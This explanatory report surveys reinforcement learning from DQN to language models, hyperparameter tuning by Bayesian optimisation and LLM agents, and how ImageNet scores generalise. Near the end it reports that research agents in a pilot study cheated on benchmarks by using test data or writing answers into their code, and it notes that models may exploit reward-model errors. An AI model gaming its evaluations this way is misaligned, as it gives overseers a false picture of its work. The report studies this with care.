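Earlier attempts to combine Q-learning with neural networks had often been unstable, because consecutive screens are nearly identical and each change to the weights also moves the targets. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues addressed both problems in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2015). They trained the network on random samples from a memory of the last million steps, and they calculated the targets with a separate copy of the network that they updated only periodically.

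### One method, 49 networks

DeepMind tested DQN on 49 Atari games, using the same architecture and settings for all of them. It had chosen the settings after an informal search on five of the games. DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 games. It reached "human level" on 29, which Mnih and colleagues defined as at least 75% of a professional tester's score, counting random play as zero. DQN did worst at games that require long plans. On Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must find keys and cross several rooms, it scored about the same as random play.

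DeepMind trained a new network for each game, so the results show that one method can produce 49 narrow systems. The Breakout network couldn't have played some of the other games, because it had one output for each valid action and the number of valid actions varied between games.

DQN's success was also partly due to assumptions that DeepMind built into the network, such as the idea that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears on the screen. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) expressed such assumptions as simple features, without a deep network, and got results competitive with DQN's. By 2020, a system with an added controller to manage its learning had succeeded at 57 games (*Learning to Play*, 2026).

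### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind's board-game programs needed less human help with each version. AlphaGo started from human play: DeepMind trained a network to predict the moves of strong players and then improved it through games against earlier versions of itself. Another network estimated who would win from a given position, and a search program used both networks to decide which lines of play to examine. (DeepMind tuned some of AlphaGo's settings with Bayesian optimisation.)

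AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, used no human games. It began with random moves and learned only by playing itself. It still used some knowledge specific to Go, such as that rotating the board doesn't change who is winning. AlphaZero dropped this too, since it isn't true of chess. Given only the rules, AlphaZero reached a superhuman level within 24 hours at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). DeepMind again trained a separate network for each game, so the network that played chess couldn't play Go.

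AlphaZero needed the rules to work out which position each move would lead to during its search. MuZero, which DeepMind described in 2019, instead learned to predict the reward, the likely outcome and the promising next moves. It could therefore plan in Atari games without a description of how they worked. But it still learned by playing the real games, which applied the rules and provided the score.

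All of these programs relied on a clear reward and a huge number of easily run trials. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) reports that AlphaZero trained for chess by playing about 44 million games against itself in about nine hours. MuZero's largest Atari runs used about 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of play at normal speed.

A harder game also made human data necessary again. According to *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a sceptical 2025 blog post, DeepMind's AlphaStar could not learn the strategy game StarCraft II from scratch. It first imitated a large collection of human games, then played against itself for what the post gives as 60,000 years. Someone who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have only about 23 years of practice, so the post concludes that people learn the game more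 than 2,500 times faster.

The post treats fast learning as the core of general intelligence. It repeats a conjecture by some top players that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because its opponents learned to beat it over repeated games, while AlphaStar had stopped learning. The explanation is anecdotal, but it describes a real difference between a skill that stays fixed after training and one that keeps adapting.

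### Why people learned faster

DQN trained on each game for the equivalent of 924 hours (about 38 days), while DeepMind's human tester practised for about two hours. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake et al., 2016) examines this difference in Frostbite, a game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. After the full 924 hours, DQN scored less than 10% of what the tester did. Two later versions reached 83% and 96% of the tester's score, but the first of them was still below 3.5% after two hours of play, compared with about 1.5% for random play.

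Two of the authors then watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and tried the game themselves. Within 20 minutes they scored 7,810 and 6,710 in single sessions, against the tester's average of 4,335. The test was small and informal, but the difference in learning speed is too large to depend on who was playing.

One reviewer objected that DQN and the human players were solving different tasks, because people come to a new game with years of experience. They already know that objects persist, that falling into icy water is bad and that games have goals. This experience makes the comparison unfair as a test of learning algorithms, but it also makes the comparison relevant to transfer, since people learned Frostbite quickly by using what they had learned elsewhere.

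Lake and colleagues also listed new goals that a person could adopt immediately, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by only a little. DQN would have needed more training for each goal, because it estimated only the score it had learned to maximise.

Researchers later reduced how much practice agents needed. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the Atari 100K benchmark, which allows an agent about two hours of play on each of 26 games. In 2021 EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, passed the human score on the median game under this limit. Reinforcement learning therefore does not have to be slow, at least on Atari. But EfficientZero also learned each game separately, so it did not use what it learned in one game to play another, as people do.

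### Changing the game after training

A more direct test is to train an agent on one version of a game and then alter the game. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky and colleagues (2017) trained A3C, a successor to DQN, on standard Breakout and tested it on variants without further training. When the paddle sat a few pixels higher, A3C averaged 0.6 points from the image alone and 11.1 when it also received labels for the objects. With a wall in the middle of the screen, it averaged 9.6 from the image alone and 8.0 with the labels.

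Kansky and colleagues' system, Schema Networks, averaged 41.4 and 35.2 on the same two variants. It learned causal rules, for example that a ball bounces off a paddle, and used them to plan its moves. These rules still held when the layout changed, while A3C's learned responses no longer fitted. But Schema Networks had to be given a list of objects and their parts, and the game was simple and had no randomness. It is also unclear how much skill A3C lost, because Kansky and colleagues did not report its score on standard Breakout. A3C had trained on only 200,000 frames, less than an hour of play, and may not have been very good to begin with.

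In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues tested trained agents on 15 altered Atari games and compared them with about 130 people, each of whom had played the original version of one game for up to half an hour. They altered the games by editing the console's memory during play, mostly to make the games easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars.

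People did better on 13 of the 15 altered games and worse on two, but the agents' scores fell on most of them. Even IMPALA, the best of the standard agents, lost more than half its score on 10 of them. Across a larger set of variants, however, it stayed above the human expert level on average.

In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, a change that makes the game easier can hurt an agent's performance. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle with the ball, so the paddle's position reveals the ball's height, and agents learned to rely on that position. When researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved, the agents played worse, even though the ball was still visible. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and a test on the original game can't detect it because the shortcut works there.

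Agents rely on shortcuts partly because of how researchers train them. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could train agents on any number of them and test them on new ones.

| Training levels | Small network: seen levels | Small network: new levels | Larger network: seen levels | Larger network: new levels |
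|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |

The percentages are shares of levels completed. An agent trained on 100 levels could complete almost all of them by memorising them, but it failed a third of the new ones. With 16,000 levels, memorising was no longer effective, and the agent learned something closer to how to play CoinRun. The small network, which has the same design as DQN's, did a little worse on its training levels as their number grew. The larger network did better on new levels without doing much worse on the training levels.

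*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended this to Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels before they played new levels as well as they played familiar ones. In a further experiment, the agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels, roughly as they do in Atari. Most became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers shuffled the order, the results showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

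The agents in the Breakout and Pong experiments practised on a single unvarying game, so their results don't prove that reinforcement learning can only produce brittle skills. With enough variety in training, agents handled new levels of the game they had trained on. Learning a completely unfamiliar game is harder, and the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 now tests whether language models can do it.

### Language models and checkable answers

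A language model has read about an enormous range of subjects before any reinforcement learning begins, so it doesn't start from nothing as DQN did. It can go through the same loop. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, each action adds a word or part of a word, and the reward comes at the end. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, in which a program checks the answer. It suits mathematics, computer code, formal logic and other subjects where a program can tell right from wrong. Training tries to maximise

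average score from the checker − β × distance from the original model

where β (beta) sets how strongly the training discourages the model from drifting away from what it was. The check can still be imperfect, since a program may pass weak tests without being correct.

Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice, for an average score of 0.25. A common version of the method credits each attempt with its score minus the average, so each correct attempt gets 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The algorithm then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so training depends on the model already succeeding some of the time.

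*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) reports a test much like the altered versions of Breakout. A model learned a card game in which it had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 during training, and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate under the changed rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while fine-tuning on worked solutions lowered it to 3.4%. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and was tested with "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 80.8% to 91.8%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%.

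Reinforcement learning thus improved performance on a changed task, whereas A3C had done badly on one. But a success rate of 15% is still low, and giving a king a different value is a small change compared with moving to another subject.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 publicly available models with extra training in reasoning. Most of those that had improved at mathematics gained little on other tasks. Because these models differed in many ways, the team also trained one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone by different methods. Gains from reinforcement learning carried over well to other tasks, while fine-tuning on worked solutions often damaged general abilities. Fine-tuning also changed the model's internal workings and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did. Much of the disagreement about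 whether mathematics training transfers may therefore come from grouping the two methods together.

How well reinforcement learning carries over depends on the subject as well as the method. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) assembled 92,000 problems in six areas. Models improved at mathematics, code and science even when trained on other areas. To improve at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, they usually needed training in the area itself. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, which includes a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so reinforcement learning in another area can bring out knowledge the models already have.

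*Where and What to Reward?* (May 2026) supports this explanation. It compares training on mathematics problems, where a program checks the answers, with training on ordinary chat prompts, where a separate network called a reward model estimates how good each response is. Chat training improved performance on mathematics and code nearly as much as mathematics training did. If the gains came from learning new mathematics, chat training should have helped much less. Both kinds of training seem instead to have made models better at using what they had already learned, though the experiments covered only fairly small models that answered without extended reasoning.

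*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) partly conflicts with the findings of Cheng and colleagues, who found that mathematics benefits easily from training on other subjects. In the 2026 study, such training had little effect on mathematics or made it worse. Training on mathematics did help with code, general reasoning and database queries, by up to 25.9 points for general reasoning. The two studies' results are closer for specialised work with data, since database queries were the most isolated subject in the 2026 study.

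A difference in measurement may explain some of this conflict. The 2026 figures are bounds, or mathematically guaranteed levels of performance, and a bound can change by a different amount than the actual score. Cheng and colleagues measured scores directly and trained on a wider range of subjects, so their result is the better guide to what a user would notice.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

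Even when reinforcement learning clearly improves a model's scores, it can be unclear what the model has gained. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) let models attempt each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right, a measure called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when given one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given many, up to 256 in some tests.

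This could happen if the original model had a 2% chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt, and the trained model had a 90% chance on one and no chance on the other.

| | Average with one attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2% | 99% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but in principle it can solve fewer problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods mostly make models better at finding solutions they could already produce. This fits how the training works, because the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves.

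The conclusion is easy to overstate. With enough attempts, a model may guess a short numerical answer by luck, which makes the original model look more capable than it is. Finding a solution once in 256 attempts is also of little practical use unless something can pick out the right one. An engineer who solves a problem nine times out of ten can do a job that someone who solves it once in fifty can't, even if both know the same things. The gain in reliability therefore matters for forecasting which work machines will do, though the results of Yue and colleagues count against the claim that reinforcement learning by itself will invent whatever skills are missing.

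### Cheap trials and a checkable reward

The successes in games and mathematics are fairly strong evidence that reinforcement learning will probably eventually reach a high level on similar tasks, where a computer can easily run millions of attempts and score each one accurately. Another success of this kind should hardly change a forecast of HLMI, because it was likely whether or not HLMI was near.

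Many jobs don't meet these conditions. If each of AlphaZero's 44 million games had taken a day, as a trial in a real workplace might, playing them one after another would have taken about 120,000 years. A good simulator can avoid this problem, but someone has to build it, and an agent may learn shortcuts that work only in the simulator, just as the Pong agents relied on the opponent's paddle. Pretraining reduces the number of trials needed because the model, unlike AlphaZero, doesn't start from scratch. Reinforcement learning on language models is therefore better evidence about general AI than another board game would be, though much of the models' breadth comes from pretraining.

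The reward is harder to replace when nobody can write a program to check the work. In the experiments in *Where and What to Reward?*, models got better at open-ended tasks when a reward model scored their answers, and the gains grew as the training prompts became more open-ended. With an automatic checker, the gains soon levelled off, whatever the prompts. Success at mathematics is therefore weak evidence of progress on tasks such as giving advice or judging an essay. A reward model can extend the training to these tasks, but it makes mistakes, and a model trained on its scores may learn to exploit them.

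## Bayesian optimisation: automating the tuning of learning systems

Before a network is trained, someone has to decide how many layers it has, how far each correction moves its weights and how long training lasts. Training doesn't adjust these settings, called hyperparameters, and poor choices can make a well-designed network perform badly. In *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012) wrote that tuning was often a "black art" that relied on experience and unwritten rules of thumb, and proposed automating it.

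### Why tuning is expensive

The only sure way to find out how well a combination of settings works is to train the system with it and test the result. The simplest method is to list a few values for each setting and try every combination. An earlier team had used this method to tune a program that sorts documents by topic. There were 288 combinations of three settings, and each trial took five to ten hours, so Snoek and colleagues estimated the total at 60 to 120 days of processor time.

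DeepMind had the same problem with AlphaGo, as *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes. To test one value of one setting, the team ran 1,000 games against a fixed version of the program, which took 6.7 hours on 400 graphics processors. Testing five values for each of six settings, one setting at a time, would have taken more than eight days, and testing all 15,625 combinations would have taken about 12 years.

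Tuning one setting at a time takes less computation, but it can miss the best combination because the right value for one setting often depends on another. Chen and colleagues found that even tuning settings in pairs would miss some of AlphaGo's best combinations.

### Choosing the next trial

Bayesian optimisation uses some computing time to choose each trial carefully, so that it needs fewer trials. It begins with a handful of trials and fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to their scores. For any untried combination of settings, the model gives a mean, its best estimate of the score, and a standard deviation, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. The model assumes that similar settings get similar scores, so the standard deviation is small near past trials and larger further away.

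The program then uses a formula to rate many candidates, runs a real trial of the highest-rated one, adds the result to its records and refits the model. It repeats this cycle until time or money runs out.

Snoek's and Chen's teams both used a formula called expected improvement. This is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best score so far, counting zero whenever it fails to beat it. If higher scores are better,

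expected improvement = (μ − best) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where z = (μ − best) / σ

Here μ (mu) is the candidate's mean and σ (sigma) is its standard deviation. Φ(z) is the probability that the candidate beats the best score, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z.

Suppose the best accuracy so far is 0.80 and the program has two candidates.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
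| Mean | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Standard deviation | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| z | 0 | −0.4 |
| Chance of beating 0.80 | 50% | 34% |
| Average gain if it does | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| Expected improvement | 0.004 | 0.012 |

For B, the calculation is −0.02 × 0.345 + 0.05 × 0.368, or about 0.012. The program therefore tries B, although the model's best estimate for B is worse than the current best. If the program had considered only the chance of improvement, it would have picked A and gained very little.

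If B then scores 0.77, the refitted model has a low mean and a small standard deviation for settings close to B, so their expected improvement falls to almost zero and A becomes the better choice.

Some trials also take much longer than others, so Snoek and colleagues tried dividing the expected improvement by the predicted running time. On a task of finding patterns in protein sequences, this version needed more trials but found good settings sooner, because it learned to run quick, rough trials first.

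### Beating an expert and tuning AlphaGo

Snoek and colleagues tested the method on a network that classified small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. Alex Krizhevsky, who helped build the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, had tuned it by hand to an error rate of 18%. That equalled the best published result for systems trained without artificially enlarging the set of photographs. Bayesian optimisation of nine settings reduced the error to 14.98%. It chose a learning rate about a hundredth of Krizhevsky's, which suggests that his experience led him to search the wrong region.

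AlphaGo's team saved time by playing only 50 games per trial. With so few games, chance moves the measured win rate by about seven percentage points, so the team gave the model an estimate of this error. In two rounds of development before the match with Lee Sedol, tuning raised the program's win rate against an untuned version from 50% to 63.2% in one round and 64.4% in the other. With a tuned formula for dividing up thinking time, AlphaGo won 66.5% of games against a version that spent 30 seconds on every move.

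The gains were larger for the very fast versions of AlphaGo that generated training games. The largest gain, 300 Elo rating points, corresponds to winning about 85% of games against the untuned version. People had little experience setting up a program that had only a quarter of a second per move, so there was more room to improve the settings.

Chen and colleagues call the tuning a significant factor in AlphaGo's strength against Lee. It probably was, but a gain against another copy of the program may be smaller against a person. Nobody knows how the untuned version would have done in the match. DeepMind also tuned AlphaGo Zero with Bayesian optimisation and, according to *Learning to Play*, used the same settings for AlphaZero.

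### What people still had to do

In both cases, people decided which settings the program could change, within what limits, and what counted as a good result. These choices can be a large part of the work, as they were with AlphaGo. It judged positions both with a network that estimated the winner and by quickly playing the game out to the end. Early versions gave the two judgements a fixed weighting. The engineers suspected that the weighting should change during the game, so they wrote a formula for it and used Bayesian optimisation to find the formula's three unknown numbers.

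Two of those numbers depended so closely on each other that they were hard to tune together. The engineers plotted the results and saw that the good combinations all gave nearly the same weighting at around move 150, when AlphaGo's games against itself were often decided. They rewrote the formula around that move, which removed the problem. The search then set the third number to zero, which showed the engineers that they could drop that part of the formula. The program found good numbers for a formula that people had devised and fixed.

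The method also works less well with many settings. Chen's team tuned three to ten at a time and chose Bayesian optimisation partly because a few hundred trials were enough for that number. With five possible values each, 20 settings have about 95 trillion combinations, and a few hundred trials cover almost none of them. In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026) ran Ax, a standard Bayesian optimisation program, on an artificial test problem. Its typical result was 4.3 points from the optimum with 10 settings and 6.5 with 20. Random sampling missed by about 20 points in both cases, so Ax was still useful with 20 settings, though less than with 10.

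Ordinary training can adjust millions of weights because it calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, whereas Bayesian optimisation uses only the final score of each trial. More trials help, but the computation needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of trials, so doubling the trials makes each fit take about eight times as much computation.

### From tuning to faster research

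Standard Bayesian optimisation tunes other learning systems without improving itself, but it features in forecasts of general AI because it resembles a machine that improves itself. After tuning a Go program, it starts from nothing on an image classifier and is no better at tuning than before. It receives only a list of numbers and a score, so it has no information about what a learning rate is. Its successes alone should hardly change a forecast, and the same is true of another win at a board game.

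The better argument is indirect. If tuning takes up researchers' time, a program that does it leaves them more time for other work, and AI may progress faster. How much faster depends on how much of the work the program replaces. If research consisted of tasks done one after another, and AI removed a share s of the total time, the pace would rise by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

If tuning takes 20% of research time, automating all of it would make research at most 1.25 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require removing half of the total time, and a tenfold increase would require removing 90%. The total includes waiting for experiments to finish, and a program that proposes good experiments reduces that wait only if fewer experiments are needed.

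Bayesian optimisation alone therefore can't support a forecast of rapidly accelerating research. A program that also wrote the code, chose the experiments and interpreted the results could save a much larger share of research time. Language models that can run programs and act on the results, known as agents, now attempt all of this. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) sets them five research tasks, including improving a tuning algorithm.

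### Language-model agents as tuners

A language-model agent can use what its training text says about neural networks to start with sensible settings, and Bayesian optimisation lacks this knowledge. It is less clear whether the agent can then learn from its own trials. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, compared nine methods of improving a small language model. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one graphics processor, split into five-minute trials. The score measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. All the methods started from about 0.991.

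| Method | What it could change | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 combined with CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9739 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The training code | 0.9770 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |

TPE is a method related to Bayesian optimisation that models what good settings have in common, and CMA-ES is a search method inspired by evolution. TPE and the agent that edited code effectively tied, since their scores varied by about 0.002 or more between runs. The mid-sized model Qwen did worse than random search when restricted to the 14 settings. Ferreira and colleagues did not test Opus alone under that restriction, so the result doesn't show that the strongest models are poor at ordinary tuning.

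In two of the weaker methods, which relied on Qwen to predict which settings would do well, 48% and 61% of trials crashed because the computer ran out of memory, compared with 56% for random search and 11% for TPE. In one of the two, Qwen had the full record of earlier crashes but still did not learn to avoid them.

The combined method let a language model replace CMA-ES's suggestion in 30% of trials. In one run, Qwen changed a batch size of 61 to 64, which suits the hardware better, and replaced one pattern of connections with another that needed less memory. CMA-ES starts with no information about either advantage. But when Qwen replaced the suggestion in 80% of trials, the average score worsened to 0.9902. These results come from one task with at most three runs per method, and Ferreira and colleagues left out the time the language models took to respond.

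The agents did better in a broader comparison. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) allowed five trials on each of 30 tasks taken from published research code. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting settings, and 1 means matching the originally reported result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.407 and GPT-5.5 0.305, while random search averaged −0.034 and TPE −0.113.

These conditions suited the agents. They received a description of each task and the training logs, whereas TPE received only settings and scores. Five trials also give a statistical model very little to learn from. Huai and colleagues scored the last trial instead of the best one, which penalises methods that deliberately try uncertain settings, even though an engineer would keep the best result. The two leading agents ran only once on each task. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that agents make useful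 first guesses, but weak evidence that they search better over a long run.

Some of the improvement did come from feedback. When Huai and colleagues hid the results of each trial from a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, its score fell from 0.148 to 0.052.

Brunzema and colleagues gave an agent called Sara control of a Bayesian optimisation program. Sara could accept the program's suggestions, override them or narrow the search. On artificial problems with no description, Sara did about as well as Ax, while other methods that relied on language models sometimes did worse than random sampling. Describing the problem helped a great deal on simulated chemical reactions. On one of them, Sara's typical result was 0.7 points below the best possible yield, compared with 2.3 points for Ax and 24.6 for a method that relied on the language model's own suggestions.

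The same experiments show that good results on this kind of test can easily reflect memory rather than skill. Language models solved one standard test problem at the first attempt because its solution lies at the centre of the search space. The researchers moved the solution and renamed the settings, but an agent without the Bayesian tools still sometimes recognised standard problems from the pattern of results. On randomly generated problems, which it couldn't have seen before, the agent performed clearly better with the tools than without them.

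When the researchers changed the goal halfway through a run, Sara redefined the problem and kept the earlier results, which standard Bayesian optimisation can't do by itself. But a person still decided what the new goal should be.

### How much research agents do

In *Automating ML for Science*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom. Each agent received a scientific benchmark with its paper, code and data, and had 12 hours and eight graphics processors to improve on the best published model. The 20 benchmarks included forecasting carbon in forests and designing RNA molecules, and at least one of the four agents beat the published result on each. Claude Opus 4.6 improved results by 10.4% on average, and OpenAI's Codex by 4.4%.

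Most of the gains came from familiar engineering. Hyperparameter tuning was the most common strategy for all three agents whose methods the researchers analysed, and appeared in 56% of Opus's cases. In the largest success, Opus cut the error of a model of electricity grids by 64.4%. It did so by adding the evaluation measure to the training objective, raising one weighting from 0.1 to 0.3 and changing how the learning rate varied over time. These changes required little knowledge of electricity grids.

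The agents did better with extra instructions for generating ideas and managing experiments, which raised Opus's average to 20.1%. Some of the shortfall therefore came from how the agents worked by default, and a single test can underestimate what a model can do.

People also had to stop the agents from cheating on the benchmarks. In a pilot study with the original code, agents cheated on 5 of 12 tasks, for example by using the test data to choose a model or by writing the answers into the program. Zhong and colleagues then rebuilt each task by hand and kept the test data away from the agents, and their checks found no cheating in the main study. A laboratory that counted improved scores without such precautions would overestimate how much research its agents had done.

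Anthropic's measurement of its own pace is more informative about how much AI speeds up a whole laboratory than benchmark scores, which don't measure this, or OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.3-Codex helped to create itself, which includes no figure for the time saved. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. By the formula above, AI had therefore not halved the time Anthropic's research takes, though it may have cut it by a third, which would make the work 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic made this assessment itself, and it is hard for any laboratory to tell what caused a change in pace when it hires staff and buys computers while adopting new tools.

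## Computer vision: human-level test scores and performance outside the test

In 2015 computer programs began to beat the published human score on ImageNet, the photograph-sorting contest that supplied Shakirov's steepest trend. That comparison used one collection of photographs, and researchers have since measured how well such programs do on others.

### From pixels to a label

The winning programs were convolutional networks. Such a network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, for the brightness of red, green and blue. The first layer slides small filters across this grid. A filter is a block of weights, often three pixels by three. At each position, the network multiplies each brightness value under the filter by the matching weight and adds up the products.

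A 3 × 3 filter for a single colour might have weights of −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. Its output is the sum of each weight multiplied by the brightness of the pixel beneath it. Over a patch where the left column has a brightness of 10 and the right column 200, the output is 3 × (200 − 10) = 570. Over a plain wall of uniform brightness, it is 0. The filter therefore picks out vertical edges that are dark on the left and bright on the right. Engineers choose the size of the filters, but training sets the weights.

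The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, which records where the edges are. The network sets negative values to zero and often shrinks the map by keeping only the largest value in each block of four. The next layer's filters take all the maps from the first layer as input, so they can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners. Later layers respond to textures and then to parts of objects, such as wheels or eyes. The final layer turns the last maps into a score for every label.

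A convolutional layer needs few weights because it applies the same filters across the whole image. A three-by-three filter on a colour photograph has 27 weights, while a unit connected to every pixel of a photograph 224 pixels wide and high would need 150,528. Reusing weights this way assumes that an edge means much the same wherever it appears. The same assumption helped DQN play Atari games.

### The ImageNet record and its human baseline

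Contestants trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, then tested them on unseen photographs. A program could make five guesses for each photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong.

| Year | Winning top-5 error |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 16.4% (15.3% with extra training images) |
| 2013 | 11.7% (11.2% with extra training images) |
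| 2014 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 3.57% |
| 2017 | 2.25% |

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error rate of 4.94% in February 2015, below the human rate of 5.1%. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) instead credits ResNet, the winner later that year, with being the first to beat the human error rate.

The 5.1% was the error rate of one expert, who had learned most of the categories and labelled 1,500 test photographs, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Another expert, who had practised less, labelled 258 photographs and got 12.0% wrong. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, got 5.8% of those 258 wrong, so if the less practised expert had been the standard, computer vision would have reached a human-level score a year earlier. On the 204 photographs that both experts labelled, the human error falls to 2.4% if a photograph counts as correct when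 either expert got it right, about half of GoogLeNet's 4.9%.

With only 1,500 photographs, chance can easily move a 5% error rate by a percentage point in either direction. The difference between 4.94% and the expert's 5.1% is therefore too small to be meaningful, but ResNet's 3.57% was clearly better.

The experts often confused similar categories (ImageNet includes 120 breeds of dog) or didn't realise that the right category was on the list. A program that has memorised the list therefore has an advantage that has little to do with vision. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* cautions that its result does not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general.

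*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces how ImageNet came to stand for vision as a whole. Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, described it as an attempt to map "the entire world of objects", and AI researchers later cited rising scores as progress towards general AI. Raji and colleagues argue that no fixed dataset can measure a general ability, because people choose its categories and pictures for practical reasons. They compare such a dataset to a museum in a children's story that claims to hold everything in the world but has a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

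A finite test can still be useful if its scores predict performance outside the test. A driving test on a few local roads does this to some extent, and researchers can check whether ImageNet scores do too.

### New photographs of the same objects

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested existing networks on 10,000 new photographs. They repeated the original procedure as closely as they could, collecting the photographs from the same website, Flickr, and asking online workers to confirm the labels. First-guess accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for most networks, and the best one dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. The loss was equal to about five years of progress on the original test.

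One possible cause was that researchers had gradually fitted their designs to the old test photographs. If so, the newest networks should have lost the most, but the networks' ranking hardly changed and the better ones lost slightly less. Another cause was that the new photographs were harder. The team had tried to match the difficulty by choosing photographs whose labels a similar share of workers had confirmed, but with only a few workers per photograph, some unclear ones were included by chance. Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this in 2020 and estimated that this sampling error accounted for about 8 of the 11.7 points lost on average.

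In 2020, Shankar and colleagues gave both the original and new test sets to five trained people, who scored about the same on each. Every network did worse on the new set, even though the shift between the two was small and unintended.

ObjectNet, which Barbu, Mayo and colleagues published in 2019, deliberately introduced a much larger shift. People who post photographs online tend to show a chair upright, from the front and in a room. Barbu's team paid workers to photograph objects in their own homes and told them which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. The resulting 50,000 photographs show 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On those 113, networks scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet.

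Part of this drop occurred because many photographs showed several objects, and it was unclear which one the label referred to. When Ali Borji later cropped the photographs to the labelled object, the networks did considerably better, but still far worse than on ImageNet. A person can recognise a hammer lying on a bed, but many of the networks had apparently learned what hammers look like in typical photographs of hammers.

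### Texture instead of shape

Image networks took shortcuts, as the Pong agents did. Geirhos and colleagues (2019) demonstrated one with pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as the outline of a cat filled in with elephant skin. When people chose one of the two answers, they went by shape 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, went by shape 22% of the time and by texture the rest of the time.

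Texture is a good clue on ImageNet, where fur and feathers identify most animals, so the ordinary test didn't reveal the network's reliance on it. Geirhos's team then repainted the training photographs in the styles of random artworks, which made texture useless. When trained on these pictures, the same network went by shape 81% of the time. The preference for texture therefore came mostly from the training data, like the memorising in CoinRun.

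### Whether better ImageNet scores helped elsewhere

A network can lose accuracy on new photographs and still be a better starting point for other tasks than earlier networks. Developers often pretrain networks on ImageNet, so two teams asked whether networks that score higher on ImageNet also perform better after fine-tuning.

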